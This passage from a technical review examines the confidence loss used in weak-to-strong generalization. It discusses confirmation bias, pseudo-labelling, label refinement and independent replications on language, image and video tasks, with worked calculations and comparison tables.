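The confidence loss could in principle apply to ChatGPT preference data, because each comparison has two possible answers. But the paper contains no curve or PGR for the loss on this task, and it lists generative finetuning as the best method. In the announcement, Burns and colleagues write that the confidence loss "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data". This implies that they saw no useful gain, but they do not say which value of α they used or whether the loss matched naive finetuning or did worse. It is therefore unclear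 how large the failure was or whether different settings would have changed the result.

The experiments also don't explain why reward modeling was so much harder than the language datasets. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not naturally represent which of two replies people prefer. If so, the confidence loss could do little to help, because it would train the student on its own predictions when those are close to guesses. The gain from generative finetuning fits this explanation. The researchers did not report combining the two methods, which would have tested whether the loss starts to help once the student represents the task more clearly.

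## Confirmation bias: when the student reinforces its own early mistakes

A loss term that trains a student on its own predictions also reinforces the wrong ones, a problem researchers call confirmation bias. When the student uses a mistaken prediction as a label, it becomes more confident in the mistake, so its next label for the same example is wrong too.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "no". The supervisor correctly gives "yes" a probability of only 0.3, but the student gives it 0.55, which is slightly wrong. With α = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5, the mixed target is 0.825, so training raises the student's probability of "yes". The student's next hardened prediction is then 1 again, and the supervisor's correct label alone can't reverse the error. Naive finetuning would have corrected it. Because all questions share the same weights, the update also makes "yes" more likely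 on similar questions.

### Pseudo-labels that make a network worse

The feedback is easiest to see in image classification, where the correct answers are known and training can run for a long time. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with correct labels for only 500 or 4,000 images. The network first made ten passes over the labelled images. It then trained on all the images, using its predictions from each pass as labels for the unlabelled images in the next. One penalty discouraged it from giving every image the same class, and another discouraged uncertain predictions.

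They tried two remedies. The first, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same random proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". This keeps the network from becoming very sure of any label. The second puts at least 16 correctly labelled images in every batch of 100, because with only 500 labelled images, a random batch would contain about one. The table shows the error on held-out images.

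| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With at least 16 labelled images per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained only on the labelled images had an error of 43.6% with 500 labels and 19.3% with 4,000. Pseudo-labels alone therefore reduced error substantially with 4,000 labels but increased it with 500, when the network's first predictions were poor. The reversal is large, although the comparison is rough because the labelled-only runs used extra image distortions and a different test set.

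Arazo and colleagues also measured how certain the network was when it was wrong. This certainty rose dramatically during training with pseudo-labels alone, and both remedies reduced it. The remedies were less reliable on some networks than on others. With 500 labels and both remedies, a network with 1.5 million parameters had an error of 29.5%, while networks with 3 million and 11 million had about 14%. Switching off a random 10% of the small network during training cut its error to 14.1%, but switching off 30% gave an error of 30.6%.

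*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that the bias grows as labels become scarcer, and suggests that most of the overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels may happen early in training. Extra labels from clustering the images improved the result, and helped more when the network received them early.

Neither remedy transfers easily to weak-to-strong training. The only labels come from the supervisor, so a developer has no known correct labels to add to each batch, and the confidence loss reduces the weight of the weak labels as training goes on. Blending two written questions doesn't produce a third, so mixup would have to blend the model's internal representations instead. But the student is pretrained, so its first predictions are far better than those of a network that starts from scratch with 500 pictures.

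### Learning the pattern before the errors

A network trained on partly wrong labels often learns the correct pattern first. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020), Liu, Razavian and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. For a while the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, but later it memorized the wrong labels.

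They proved that a linear classifier behaves the same way on two Gaussian clusters when the number of dimensions is a little below the number of examples. For example, suppose a yes-or-no task has 100 examples, 60 labelled correctly and 40 incorrectly. An undecided classifier predicts 0.5 everywhere, so each label pushes its prediction with a strength of 0.5. The correct labels push with a total of 30 and the wrong ones with 20, so the classifier moves in the right direction. Once it gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the totals are 60 × 0.4 = 24 and 40 × 0.6 = 24, and they cancel. After that, the loss can fall only if the classifier treats individual examples differently. With enough dimensions, it can do this by using the peculiarities of each mislabelled example to fit its label.

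Their method, early-learning regularization, tries to hold on to the early stage. For each example it keeps a running average t of the network's past predictions, and adds a term that rewards agreement with it. In a yes-or-no task with label y, the loss is

L = CE(p, y) + λ log(1 − [p t + (1 − p)(1 − t)])

The number λ sets the weight of the new term. When the current prediction p and the average t are both confident and agree, the expression in square brackets is close to 1 and the logarithm lowers the loss sharply.

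The term has a different gradient from a hardened prediction. If t = 1, it reduces to λ log(1 − p), whose gradient with respect to the logit is −λp. At p = 0.9, the term pushes the logit up with strength 0.9λ, whereas a hardened label of 1 pushes it up with strength 0.1. A wrong label of 0 pushes the logit down with strength 0.9, so the two cancel at λ = 1. On correctly labelled examples, the term also keeps the network learning after the gradient of the ordinary loss is close to zero.

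Liu and colleagues reached 89.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors, against 81.9% for ordinary training and 82.2% for the fixed mixture of Reed and colleagues. When the wrong labels depended on the true class, which is closer to how people make mistakes, the figures, also at 40% errors, were 90.1%, 80.1% and 81.2% respectively. The gain was smaller on the naturally mislabelled clothing photographs of Clothing1M, where ordinary training reached 69.1% and their method 72.9%.

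The running average changes slowly, so it carries some of the network's early answers into later training. The confidence loss instead computes each hardened prediction only from the student's current state. If the weak labels on other questions have already led the student to adopt the supervisor's answer, the auxiliary term reinforces that answer.

A running average can also preserve mistakes, because it retains whatever the network learned first. The theorem assumes random label errors, but a weak supervisor's errors often have a pattern, which the student may learn at the same time as the task. Still, students in OpenAI's experiments often improved and then got worse within a short run, as we would expect from early learning.

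Yao and colleagues give a formula for how far from the correct solution the supervisor's bias can stop the student's progress. A student that starts close enough to that solution is guaranteed to be pulled toward it only while its distance from it exceeds φ/μ, where φ bounds the supervisor's bias and μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student toward the solution.

### When keeping a disagreement pays

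How much confirmation bias costs depends on how often the student is right when it disagrees. The following calculation does not come from Burns and colleagues. Let a be the supervisor's accuracy, d the share of questions on which the student disagrees with it, and q the share of those disagreements in which the student is right. In a yes-or-no task, the student gains dq and loses d(1 − q):

student accuracy = a + d(2q − 1)

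Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student settles into disagreeing with it on 20%. If the student is right in 70% of those disagreements (q = 0.7), then in every 100 questions it corrects 14 of the supervisor's errors and gets wrong 6 questions the supervisor got right, so its accuracy is 78%. If q = 0.4, it corrects 8 errors and introduces 12, so its accuracy is 66%, below the supervisor's.

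The auxiliary term mostly changes d, because it preserves disagreements that naive finetuning would have removed, whether or not the student is right in them. If naive finetuning had cut the disagreements to 5% of questions with the same q, the student would have reached 72% accuracy in the first case and 69% in the second. The loss therefore raises the good student's accuracy by six points and lowers the poor student's by three.

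Rearranging the formula shows that q is above one half exactly when the student is more accurate than the supervisor at the moment the disagreements become fixed. The same holds for any subset of the questions. A well-calibrated supervisor is right on 90% of the questions where it is 90% confident, so the student's disagreements there help only if the student is right on more than 90% of those questions.

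This is a reason to limit α. At α = 0.2, a disagreement sustains itself only where the supervisor's confidence is below 62.5%, whereas an α above 0.5 also sustains disagreements where the supervisor is most confident and so most likely to be right. Setting α to 0.75 therefore suits a student that is more accurate than its supervisor even on the answers the supervisor is most confident in. That is plausible for GPT-4 with a tiny supervisor, but much less so for a student only slightly larger than its supervisor.

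Burns and colleagues got slightly worse results with smaller students. These results are consistent with this account but don't test it, because the paper reports neither q nor the students' accuracy at the end of the warm-up. Errors from the median threshold could also have contributed, since a less certain student makes more predictions near the threshold.

The loss does not always hurt small students. In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, it slightly improved GPT-2-series students on a dataset about harmless answers. The researchers set α to 0.2 because they used small batches and wanted to limit the instability that the loss causes within a batch. At that setting, the term can protect the student's disagreements only where the supervisor is unsure, so it can do little good or harm. The result is compatible with the calculation, which depends on the student's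 accuracy relative to its supervisor's, not on its size as such.

### How long to wait

The warm-up determines when the student's disagreements with its supervisor become permanent. Suppose a student trained by a 70%-accurate supervisor starts at 50% accuracy, rises to 78% as the weak labels teach it the task, and then falls to 72% as it learns the supervisor's errors. If raising α made every answer permanent at once, the student would keep the accuracy it had at that moment. Raising α when the student was at 60% would leave it ten points below the supervisor, raising it at the peak would leave it eight points above, and waiting until the end would leave it two points above.

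A longer warm-up does no harm when its labels are correct. When Arazo and colleagues extended their warm-up on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, the error stayed in the same range. In weak-to-strong training, the student learns the task and the supervisor's mistakes from the same labels, so every extra step of warm-up also trains it on those mistakes.

There may be no good time to introduce the confidence loss if the student learns to copy the weak labels before it learns the task, as may have happened when OpenAI's researchers wrote the weak label into the prompt. But if the student already knows the task and only needs to learn the answer format, a short warm-up is enough.

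The warm-up length that Burns and colleagues chose, 20% of training, has become something of a convention. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) uses the same length and two values of α, and *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) keeps the linear increase from zero to a chosen maximum. The best length presumably depends on the student and the supervisor, and some later work on losses with a separate weight for each label has varied it. A developer without correct answers can't find the best length by measuring accuracy on weak labels, because a student that copies the supervisor's mistakes scores higher on them.

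### Rewriting the labels before training

A developer can also remove the feedback from the training loop by having the strong model rewrite the labels once and then training on the new labels. EleutherAI tested one form of relabelling on open models.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*, call their version refinement. They put several weakly labelled examples in the strong model's prompt, ask it to write a new answer to each training question, and finetune it on the new answers. In one test, weak models taught GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini to talk like a pirate. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B named John Wayne, in pirate speech. GPT-3.5, after reading other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the pirate speech and correctly named Paul Newman.

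Their theory treats a language model as a mixture of "concepts", such as personas, and treats the weak supervisor's examples as evidence about which concept the user wants. Under strong simplifying assumptions, the probability that the model picks the wrong concept falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, but more slowly when the supervisor is weaker.

They also compared refinement with a substitute for the confidence loss. OpenAI does not let users change the loss when they finetune its models, so they gave each training question two answers, one from the weak model and one from the strong model itself. A GPT-4o judge scored the results from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. GPT-4o-mini scored as follows with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor and questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

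| Training data | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Refined answers | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Weak answers passed through an intermediate model | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Weak answers and the strong model's own answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

When its own answers were included in the training set, the student kept its knowledge but barely learned the persona. Those answers reflected its old habits as well as its knowledge, and here the old habit was ordinary speech. This is a crude stand-in for the confidence loss, since the student wrote the answers before training and never revised them, and there was no rounding or warm-up. The real loss could well interfere less with learning the persona, because its self-labels change as the student learns.

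The same paper proves a lower limit on the error of a student that learns from weak labels while training also holds it near its starting point. Write α for the weight on the starting model, B₁ for the weak supervisor's squared bias and B₂ for the starting model's. In their linear model, the limit implies

error ≥ (1 − α)² B₁ + α² B₂

If both squared biases are 4, an even mixture of the two sources cannot reduce the error below 2. Mixing may therefore give a lower error than either source alone, but more data will not bring the error to zero. The formula doesn't apply directly to the confidence loss, which uses rounded predictions that change during training.

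Burns and colleagues ask whether the student beats its supervisor. Somerstep and colleagues argue that it should also beat the same strong model without weak supervision. GPT-3.5 often failed this test on mathematics, solving fewer problems after naive finetuning on weak answers than before. Training on refined answers improved GPT-3.5's results, but GPT-4o-mini gained little even from those.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves for a broader class of models that both weak training and refinement leave an error that more data cannot remove. The strong model has to infer the intended concept from examples that contain the supervisor's mistakes, without information about what those mistakes look like. With a prompt of fixed length, it generally leaves some probability on the wrong concept. If it uses the pirate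 persona for 90% of questions, the other 10% of the refined answers are in its ordinary voice, however many questions the developer adds.

The 2025 paper also describes an idealized procedure that avoids this error. It groups the strong model's outputs by concept, uses the weak labels only to decide which concept the user wants, and trains on the strong model's outputs for that concept. In a small persona experiment, the researchers clustered GPT-4o-mini's answers and finetuned on the cluster closest to the weak answers. The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas refinement transferred the persona only partly. The procedure works when the strong model already produces the wanted behaviour some of the time and that behaviour is easy to distinguish from its other behaviour. The researchers say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

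### Reusing only the student's confident answers

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, combine filtered weak labels with the student's own. The weak model answers each mathematics problem ten times. Its most common answer becomes the label, and the share of answers that match it becomes the confidence. A first student trains only on the confident labels, then answers the problems that the filter discarded. Its confident answers are added to the training set, and a fresh copy of the original strong model trains on the combined set.

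The second stage exists because filtering changes the mix of problems as well as the labels. On MATH, the harder of the two benchmarks, the strictest filter lowered the average difficulty from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale and cut the share of counting and probability problems from 10.8% to 4.3%. A student trained on the filtered set sees few hard problems like those in the test.

The table gives the PGR at each step for strong models of about 70 billion parameters, with supervisors a tenth of that size or slightly more. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems. The last column gives the gain from the second stage as a number of test questions.

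| Student and test | Naive finetuning | Confident weak labels | Plus the student's answers | Extra questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 16 of 1,319 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 0.36 | 1.13 | 1.21 | 6 of 500 |
| Deepseek, GSM8K | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 24 of 1,319 |
| Deepseek, MATH | 0.66 | 1.20 | 1.27 | 3 of 500 |

Most of the improvement came from discarding doubtful weak labels. Using the student's own answers helped in all four cases, but by no more than two percentage points, and these figures are the best over several filter settings. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, the change looks larger than it is when measured by performance gap recovered (PGR), because only about 5.6 points separate the supervisor from the ceiling.

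The method limits confirmation bias in two ways. The first student labels each discarded problem only once, so it can't keep reinforcing the same wrong label step after step. The fresh copy inherits the first student's errors only through those labels. The confidence filter offers less protection, because a wrong answer passes it when the student makes the same mistake in most of its ten attempts.

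## 2024 to 2026: independent tests on open models

OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment in which the confidence loss helped most. They have instead tested the loss on smaller open models. Most found small gains or no clear effect, and in one image classification study the loss sharply reduced accuracy on some types of image.

### Twenty-one language datasets

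EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, to supervise Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. The team assembled 25 datasets, nearly all from OpenAI's collection. It dropped four from the comparison because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999 on ROC AUC, which left no gap to recover. The team trained all models for three passes over their data with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights fixed.

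With α = 0.5, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the remaining 21 datasets. Two statistical tests estimated how often an advantage this large would appear by chance if the loss had no effect. A paired t-test, which uses the average difference, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size so that a few extreme datasets affect it less, gave p = 0.079. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05, and both tests were one-sided, which makes low values easier to get.

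Counting wins alone would give a stronger result. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen 1.3% of the time. The tests come out weaker because the auxiliary loss did worse by fairly wide margins on the other five datasets. The Wilcoxon figure implies that, when the 21 differences are ranked by size, those five had an average rank of about 15, where 11 would be typical. This calculation is not in EleutherAI's report, and it treats the datasets as unrelated, although some are closely related. It suggests that the auxiliary loss helped a little on most datasets and hurt more on a few.

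### Why a large effect was unlikely at this size

EleutherAI points out that OpenAI also saw little effect with models of about this size. To find its own pair on OpenAI's plots, the team had to estimate pretraining compute. It assumed that GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, which OpenAI has not confirmed, and that developers increase the amount of training text in proportion to the size of the model. Compute is roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so under this assumption

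compute ∝ (number of parameters)²

Llama 3 8B, the student, has 1/250 of GPT-4's assumed parameters and therefore about 1/62,500 of its compute. Qwen1.5 0.5B, the supervisor, has 1/4,000 of the parameters and 1/16,000,000 of the compute. The student thus has 256 times its supervisor's compute, whereas OpenAI's most extreme pair differed by a factor of about ten million. Near the point where EleutherAI's pair falls, the curves for naive finetuning and the confidence loss are close together.

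The estimate probably places Llama 3 8B too low, because developers now train small models on far more text than the proportional rule implies. A student with more pretraining should gain more from the loss, so the argument may slightly overstate how much the student's small scale explains a weak result. Still, a weak result with an eight-billion-parameter student is no evidence against OpenAI's large gain with GPT-4.

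### Other ways to trust the student

EleutherAI tried two other changes to the loss. One replaced the hardened prediction with an entropy penalty. The other, a confidence window, kept ordinary cross-entropy but skipped every question on which the student was more confident than the median weak label. For example, if half the weak labels lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the window skips a question where the student's probability is 0.85 but trains as usual on one where it is 0.75. The window therefore protects confident answers without strengthening them. Neither change was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

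EleutherAI also tried relabelling, which it calls strong-to-strong training. The trained student relabels its training set, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the new labels. If the student is more accurate on that set than its supervisor was, the new labels are better than the old ones, and even a copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI adds that after many rounds the student might settle on whatever rule is most natural for the pretrained model, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

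In a third group of experiments, EleutherAI fitted probes to the weak labels. Probes are simple classifiers that take the strong model's internal activations as input. One kind gave each question the average label of its 50 nearest neighbours, and the other was logistic regression. EleutherAI used the probes in place of the student, to relabel the training set, or to discard the 10% of examples on which probe and supervisor disagreed most. Results were poor on many datasets, though the probes occasionally beat the ordinary student.

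EleutherAI concludes that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. Comparing the student with the ceiling model cannot settle this, because the ceiling model learns from correct labels. Its advantage may come from new learning as well as from knowledge the weak labels failed to bring out.

### Reversing the cross-entropy

The usual loss treats the weak label w as the target and the student's probability p as the guess. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* proposes swapping them:

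ordinary: −[ w log p + (1 − w) log(1 − p) ]

reversed: −[ p log w + (1 − p) log(1 − w) ]

The argument is that the ordinary loss makes the student match all of the supervisor's probabilities, including small ones that are mostly noise, while the reversed loss lets it focus on the answers the supervisor favours. In a yes-or-no task where the student gives "yes" probability p and the supervisor gives it w, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is p − w for the ordinary loss and −p(1 − p) log(w / (1 − w)) for the reversed one. If w = 0.3, a student at p = 0.9 gets a downward push of 0.6 from the ordinary loss but only 0.08 from the reversed one, because p(1 − p) is small when the student is confident. At p = 0.525 the pushes are nearly equal, at 0.225 and 0.21.

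The reversed loss only delays imitation. It is lowest when the student is completely certain of the supervisor's preferred answer, so a long enough run would still make the student copy the supervisor. In short runs the delay can be useful. The experiments used two sets of paired chatbot replies, one about harmlessness and one about helpfulness, and each student made one pass over 4,000 pairs with weak labels. With no confidence term, the reversed loss matched or beat the ordinary one in 10 of 12 pairings of GPT-2 models. With the newer Pythia models, reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12, which the researchers attribute to cleaner labels from better supervisors.

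They tested the confidence loss only with GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data, at α = 0.2, and inferred a slight gain by comparing two bar charts of three-run averages. Replacing the weak-label term with its reversed version and keeping the auxiliary term did consistently better. The harmlessness task is the same kind as the ChatGPT comparisons, on which OpenAI saw no useful gain, so the confidence loss's gain is mildly encouraging, but it is small and the models are old.

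The two versions protect almost the same disagreements at this α. A calculation for a single example, which is not in the paper, shows why. If the student favours "yes" and the supervisor "no", the reversed version moves the student's prediction toward

p = α / ( (1 − α) log((1 − w)/w) )

and the disagreement lasts if this is above one half. At α = 0.2 that requires w above 0.378, compared with 0.375 for the ordinary version. The advantage of the reversed version therefore probably comes from its gentler pull on confident students during a short run.

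The order of the replies may also matter. The paper writes each pair with the preferred reply first, which makes "yes" the correct answer every time. If training batches keep that order and the threshold is the batch median, half the hardened predictions are wrong however good the student is. The low α would limit the effect, and shuffling the replies within each pair would avoid the problem. The paper's definition of the loss leaves the threshold open, so it is unclear whether this happened.

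### Images in hundreds of classes

Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*, tested the loss on image classification instead of yes-or-no questions. Smaller image classifiers supervised the strong student, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The main dataset, DomainNet, contains pictures of 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick line drawings, and each style was a separate task.

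They finetuned CLIP in two ways. A linear probe adds a new classification layer on top of CLIP's image features. Prompt tuning leaves both parts of CLIP unchanged and adjusts the text around each class name, then picks the class whose text best matches the image. The table shows average accuracy over the six styles.

| Training loss | Linear probe | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.66% | 55.41% |
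| Distillation | 61.07% | 60.82% |
| Confidence loss, fixed weight | 54.01% | 57.47% |
| Confidence loss, adaptive weight | 60.69% | 60.85% |

The supervisors averaged 58.47% and the ceiling models 66.54%. With a linear probe, the fixed loss left the student well below its supervisor, at a PGR of about −0.55.

The drop came from two styles: infographics, where the fixed loss cut accuracy from 30.55% to 18.37%, and line drawings, where it cut accuracy from 45.59% to 30.59%. On the other four styles, it beat cross-entropy by 0.4 to 2.0 points. Infographics and line drawings were the hardest styles, and even the ceiling models got only about half of those pictures right. A student at 30% accuracy gives itself a wrong hardened label seven times out of ten, and balancing a batch across 345 classes is impractical. In a balanced yes-or-no task, a student that guesses still gives itself the right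 label half the time.

The starting point for training probably mattered too. A new linear layer usually starts with no information about the classes, so its first hardened predictions are close to arbitrary, whereas prompt tuning starts from class names that CLIP can already match to images. With prompt tuning, the fixed loss beat cross-entropy by 2.1 points on average, and the drop shrank to 1.2 points on line drawings but was still 8.3 points on infographics. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with BLIP, another image-text model, and used a linear probe, the fixed loss again did much worse than cross-entropy on infographics and line drawings.

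How well the confidence losses compare depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues describe cross-entropy as training on a single definite class per picture, while distillation trains on the supervisor's full set of probabilities. Distillation is therefore closer to the naive finetuning in OpenAI's language experiments, and the fixed loss did worse than distillation on average with both ways of finetuning. The adaptive loss, which sets the weight according to the models' confidence, avoided the large drops but was only about as good as distillation. Li and colleagues do not state α for the fixed loss, and a smaller value might also have avoided the large drops.

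The fixed loss did help on OfficeHome, a second set of object pictures in four styles. With a linear probe it averaged 70.20%, against 67.79% for cross-entropy and 69.00% for distillation, and with prompt tuning it also beat both. The supervisors averaged 59% and the ceiling models 79%, so the student had about 20 points to gain, compared with 8 on DomainNet.

Li and colleagues' own method, which has no confidence term, did better than all of these on average, with 64.74% on DomainNet and 75.36% on OfficeHome. It trains only one vector per class on the supervisor's probabilities, starting from CLIP's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". In this setting, a good starting point and few trainable parameters preserved the student's knowledge better than the confidence loss did.

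### Supervisors and students that make different mistakes

Students gain more from weak supervision when their supervisor makes different mistakes than they do. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tested this with four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three students of 7 to 9 billion, on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks. All 180 runs used the confidence loss.

The researchers measured similarity before training by how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would predict:

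κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with unrelated errors, would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure uses the models' probabilities instead of their final answers, so two models with probabilities just above and just below one half do not count as fully disagreeing.

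Across tasks and pairs, the student's gain in accuracy had a correlation of −0.85 with similarity. Much of this is because a supervisor that is far more accurate than the untrained student has more to teach and also gives answers that differ more from the student's. Controlling for the difference in accuracy reduced the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

On average, students started at 75.1%, supervisors scored 79.2%, trained students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, which is a PGR of 0.46. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained student was right 71.9% of the time, so it had kept or recovered knowledge that the weak labels contradicted. On questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that students also learn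 things from their supervisors that correct labels alone did not bring out. But with two possible answers, some of those correct answers would come from chance.

All 180 runs used the loss, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from it. The loss might even reduce what a student learns from its supervisor, because it helps the student keep its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Running the same pairs with naive finetuning would show whether the 42.2% rises or falls without the loss.

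The same researchers compared 130 language models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, a future supervisor and student may share more of their errors. The confidence loss cannot correct a shared error, because the weak label and the student's own prediction both give the wrong answer.

### Judging the quality of videos

In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the loss to train a model that predicts how good a video will look to viewers. The student, a model of about eight billion parameters that reads video and text, compared two videos and chose one of five verdicts from "superior" to "inferior". Most of its labels came from the averaged scores of five existing quality models. Four of these have between 30 and 122 million parameters, but the fifth is slightly larger than the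 student, so "weak" describes only some of the supervisors. The rest came from videos that the researchers had blurred, compressed or otherwise damaged, so they knew the order of quality in advance.

Cao and colleagues introduced the confidence loss after averaging the supervisors and adding the damaged videos. It made almost no difference on benchmarks similar to the supervisors' training data. The rank correlation with viewers' ratings, which measures whether the model puts videos in the right order, went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the ordinary correlation from 0.863 to 0.865. They report clear gains on unfamiliar kinds of video, such as game recordings and clips with unusual frame rates, and attribute them to the student's ability to keep its own reliable predictions when the labels are noisy.

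This pattern is plausible, because the supervisors were already accurate on familiar videos, leaving few errors for the loss to correct, but did badly on unfamiliar ones. However, the weight of the confidence term adapted during training, so the result is not a test of the fixed loss. Ordinary weak labels also worked unusually well here. In an earlier experiment without the confidence loss, students trained on the best supervisor's labels scored 0.582 on unfamiliar videos, slightly above the 0.577 of students trained on the same number of human ratings, so the "ceiling" set by human ratings is not really an upper limit on such data.

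### The studies side by side

| Study and task | Strong model compared with weak | Effect of the loss | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, yes-or-no language questions | Up to ten million times the pretraining compute | Helps greatly at the widest gaps, slightly hurts small students | Tuned with correct answers |
| EleutherAI, 21 language datasets | 16 times the parameters | Small gain at most, not statistically significant | Stopped training according to weak labels |
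| *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, harmless replies | Up to about 12 times the parameters | Helps slightly | One value of α, read across two charts |
| Li and colleagues, DomainNet | CLIP and smaller image classifiers | Hurts with a linear probe, helps with prompt tuning, loses to distillation with both | Cross-entropy baseline uses definite labels, α not stated |
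| Li and colleagues, OfficeHome | CLIP and smaller image classifiers | Helps | α not stated |
| *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, 15 language tasks | About 2 to 9 times the parameters | Cannot be separated from weak training itself | No run without the loss |
| Cao and colleagues, video quality | About 66 to 270 times the parameters of four supervisors, equal to the fifth | Nothing on familiar videos, helps on unfamiliar ones | Adaptive weight, added after other improvements |

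The confidence loss helped most clearly where the student could do far better than its supervisor, as with GPT-4 and a tiny supervisor or CLIP on OfficeHome. It did the clearest harm on DomainNet's hardest styles, where most of the student's own answers were wrong. Model size is mainly a rough guide to these two conditions, and the parameter ratio alone predicts little because a large student can still be poor at a particular task.

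Several of the comparisons are probably biased toward finding no effect. EleutherAI and Li and colleagues kept the version of the student that did best on held-out weak labels, which favours students that copy the weak supervisor. OpenAI's comparison with perfect stopping showed that stopping early also removes some of the overfitting the loss is meant to prevent, so the loss has less room to improve on a baseline that stops early. The single pass over the data in the harmlessness experiments has a similar effect.

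Tuning biases the comparison in the other direction. Burns and colleagues repeatedly checked their loss against correct answers while developing it, whereas EleutherAI tested only α = 0.5 and the harmlessness experiments only α = 0.2. Some of the difference between OpenAI's results and the later ones may therefore come from tuning. The metrics also differ. EleutherAI used ROC AUC, which can hide a bias toward one class that would show up in accuracy, and the rank correlation used for videos isn't directly comparable to either.

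## 2024 to 2026: losses that weigh each label separately

With a fixed α, the student's own answer makes up the same share of the training target on every question, however likely that answer is to be correct. That share was too large for CLIP on infographics and line drawings, where most of its own answers were wrong. It can be too small on questions the student is likely to answer correctly.

In 2019, Arazo and colleagues gave each label its own weight based on the size of its loss, but loss becomes less informative when a pretrained model fits wrong labels within one pass through the data. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tried other signals, such as the student's confidence, the supervisor's confidence, agreement among several supervisors, and a separate estimate of what the student knows. Any of these signals can be misleading, and the methods differ considerably in how they handle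 that.

### The student's confidence

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced α with a weight β that they computed afresh for each image. They reasoned that a model whose probabilities lie close to its own hard label is sure of its judgement and should rely on it more. Write q₁ for the probability that the student gives to its own top class, and q₂ for the probability that it gives to the supervisor's top class. The printed formula is

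β = exp(−log q₁) / ( exp(−log q₁) + exp(−log q₂) )

Since exp(−log q) is 1/q, this simplifies to

β = q₂ / (q₁ + q₂)

The simplified form works against the stated aim. When the two models pick the same class, β is one half. When they differ, q₂ is smaller than q₁, so β is below one half and falls further as the student's confidence rises. For the student at 0.9 with a weak label of 0.2, β is 0.1 and the target is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, compared with 0.6 under a fixed α of 0.5. Reversing the sign inside each exponential would make β rise with the student's confidence, giving a β of 0.9 and a target of 0.92 in this example.

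The paper does not include this simplification, and the code behind the experiments may not follow the printed formula. However, Guo and colleagues report that β equalled 0.5 for a growing share of images as training went on, which is the value the printed formula gives whenever the student agrees with its supervisor.

In a yes-or-no task, a disagreement can survive under the printed formula, but only narrowly. While the student favours "yes" and the supervisor "no", β equals 1 − p. If each training step treats β as a constant, the prediction p settles at 1/(2 − w), where w is the weak label. With a weak label of 0.2, that is 0.56, close enough to 0.5 that a small disturbance could change the student's answer to "no".

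Most of the experiments trained the student on correct labels as well as the supervisor's, so they provide little evidence about weak-to-strong training. Guo and colleagues' claim that their method beats finetuning on a fully labelled dataset is based on those runs. In five tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the student trained only on the supervisor's predictions. The adaptive loss beat the fixed one by 0.19 to 0.42 percentage points. These students started from random weights, so they had no pretrained knowledge to preserve.

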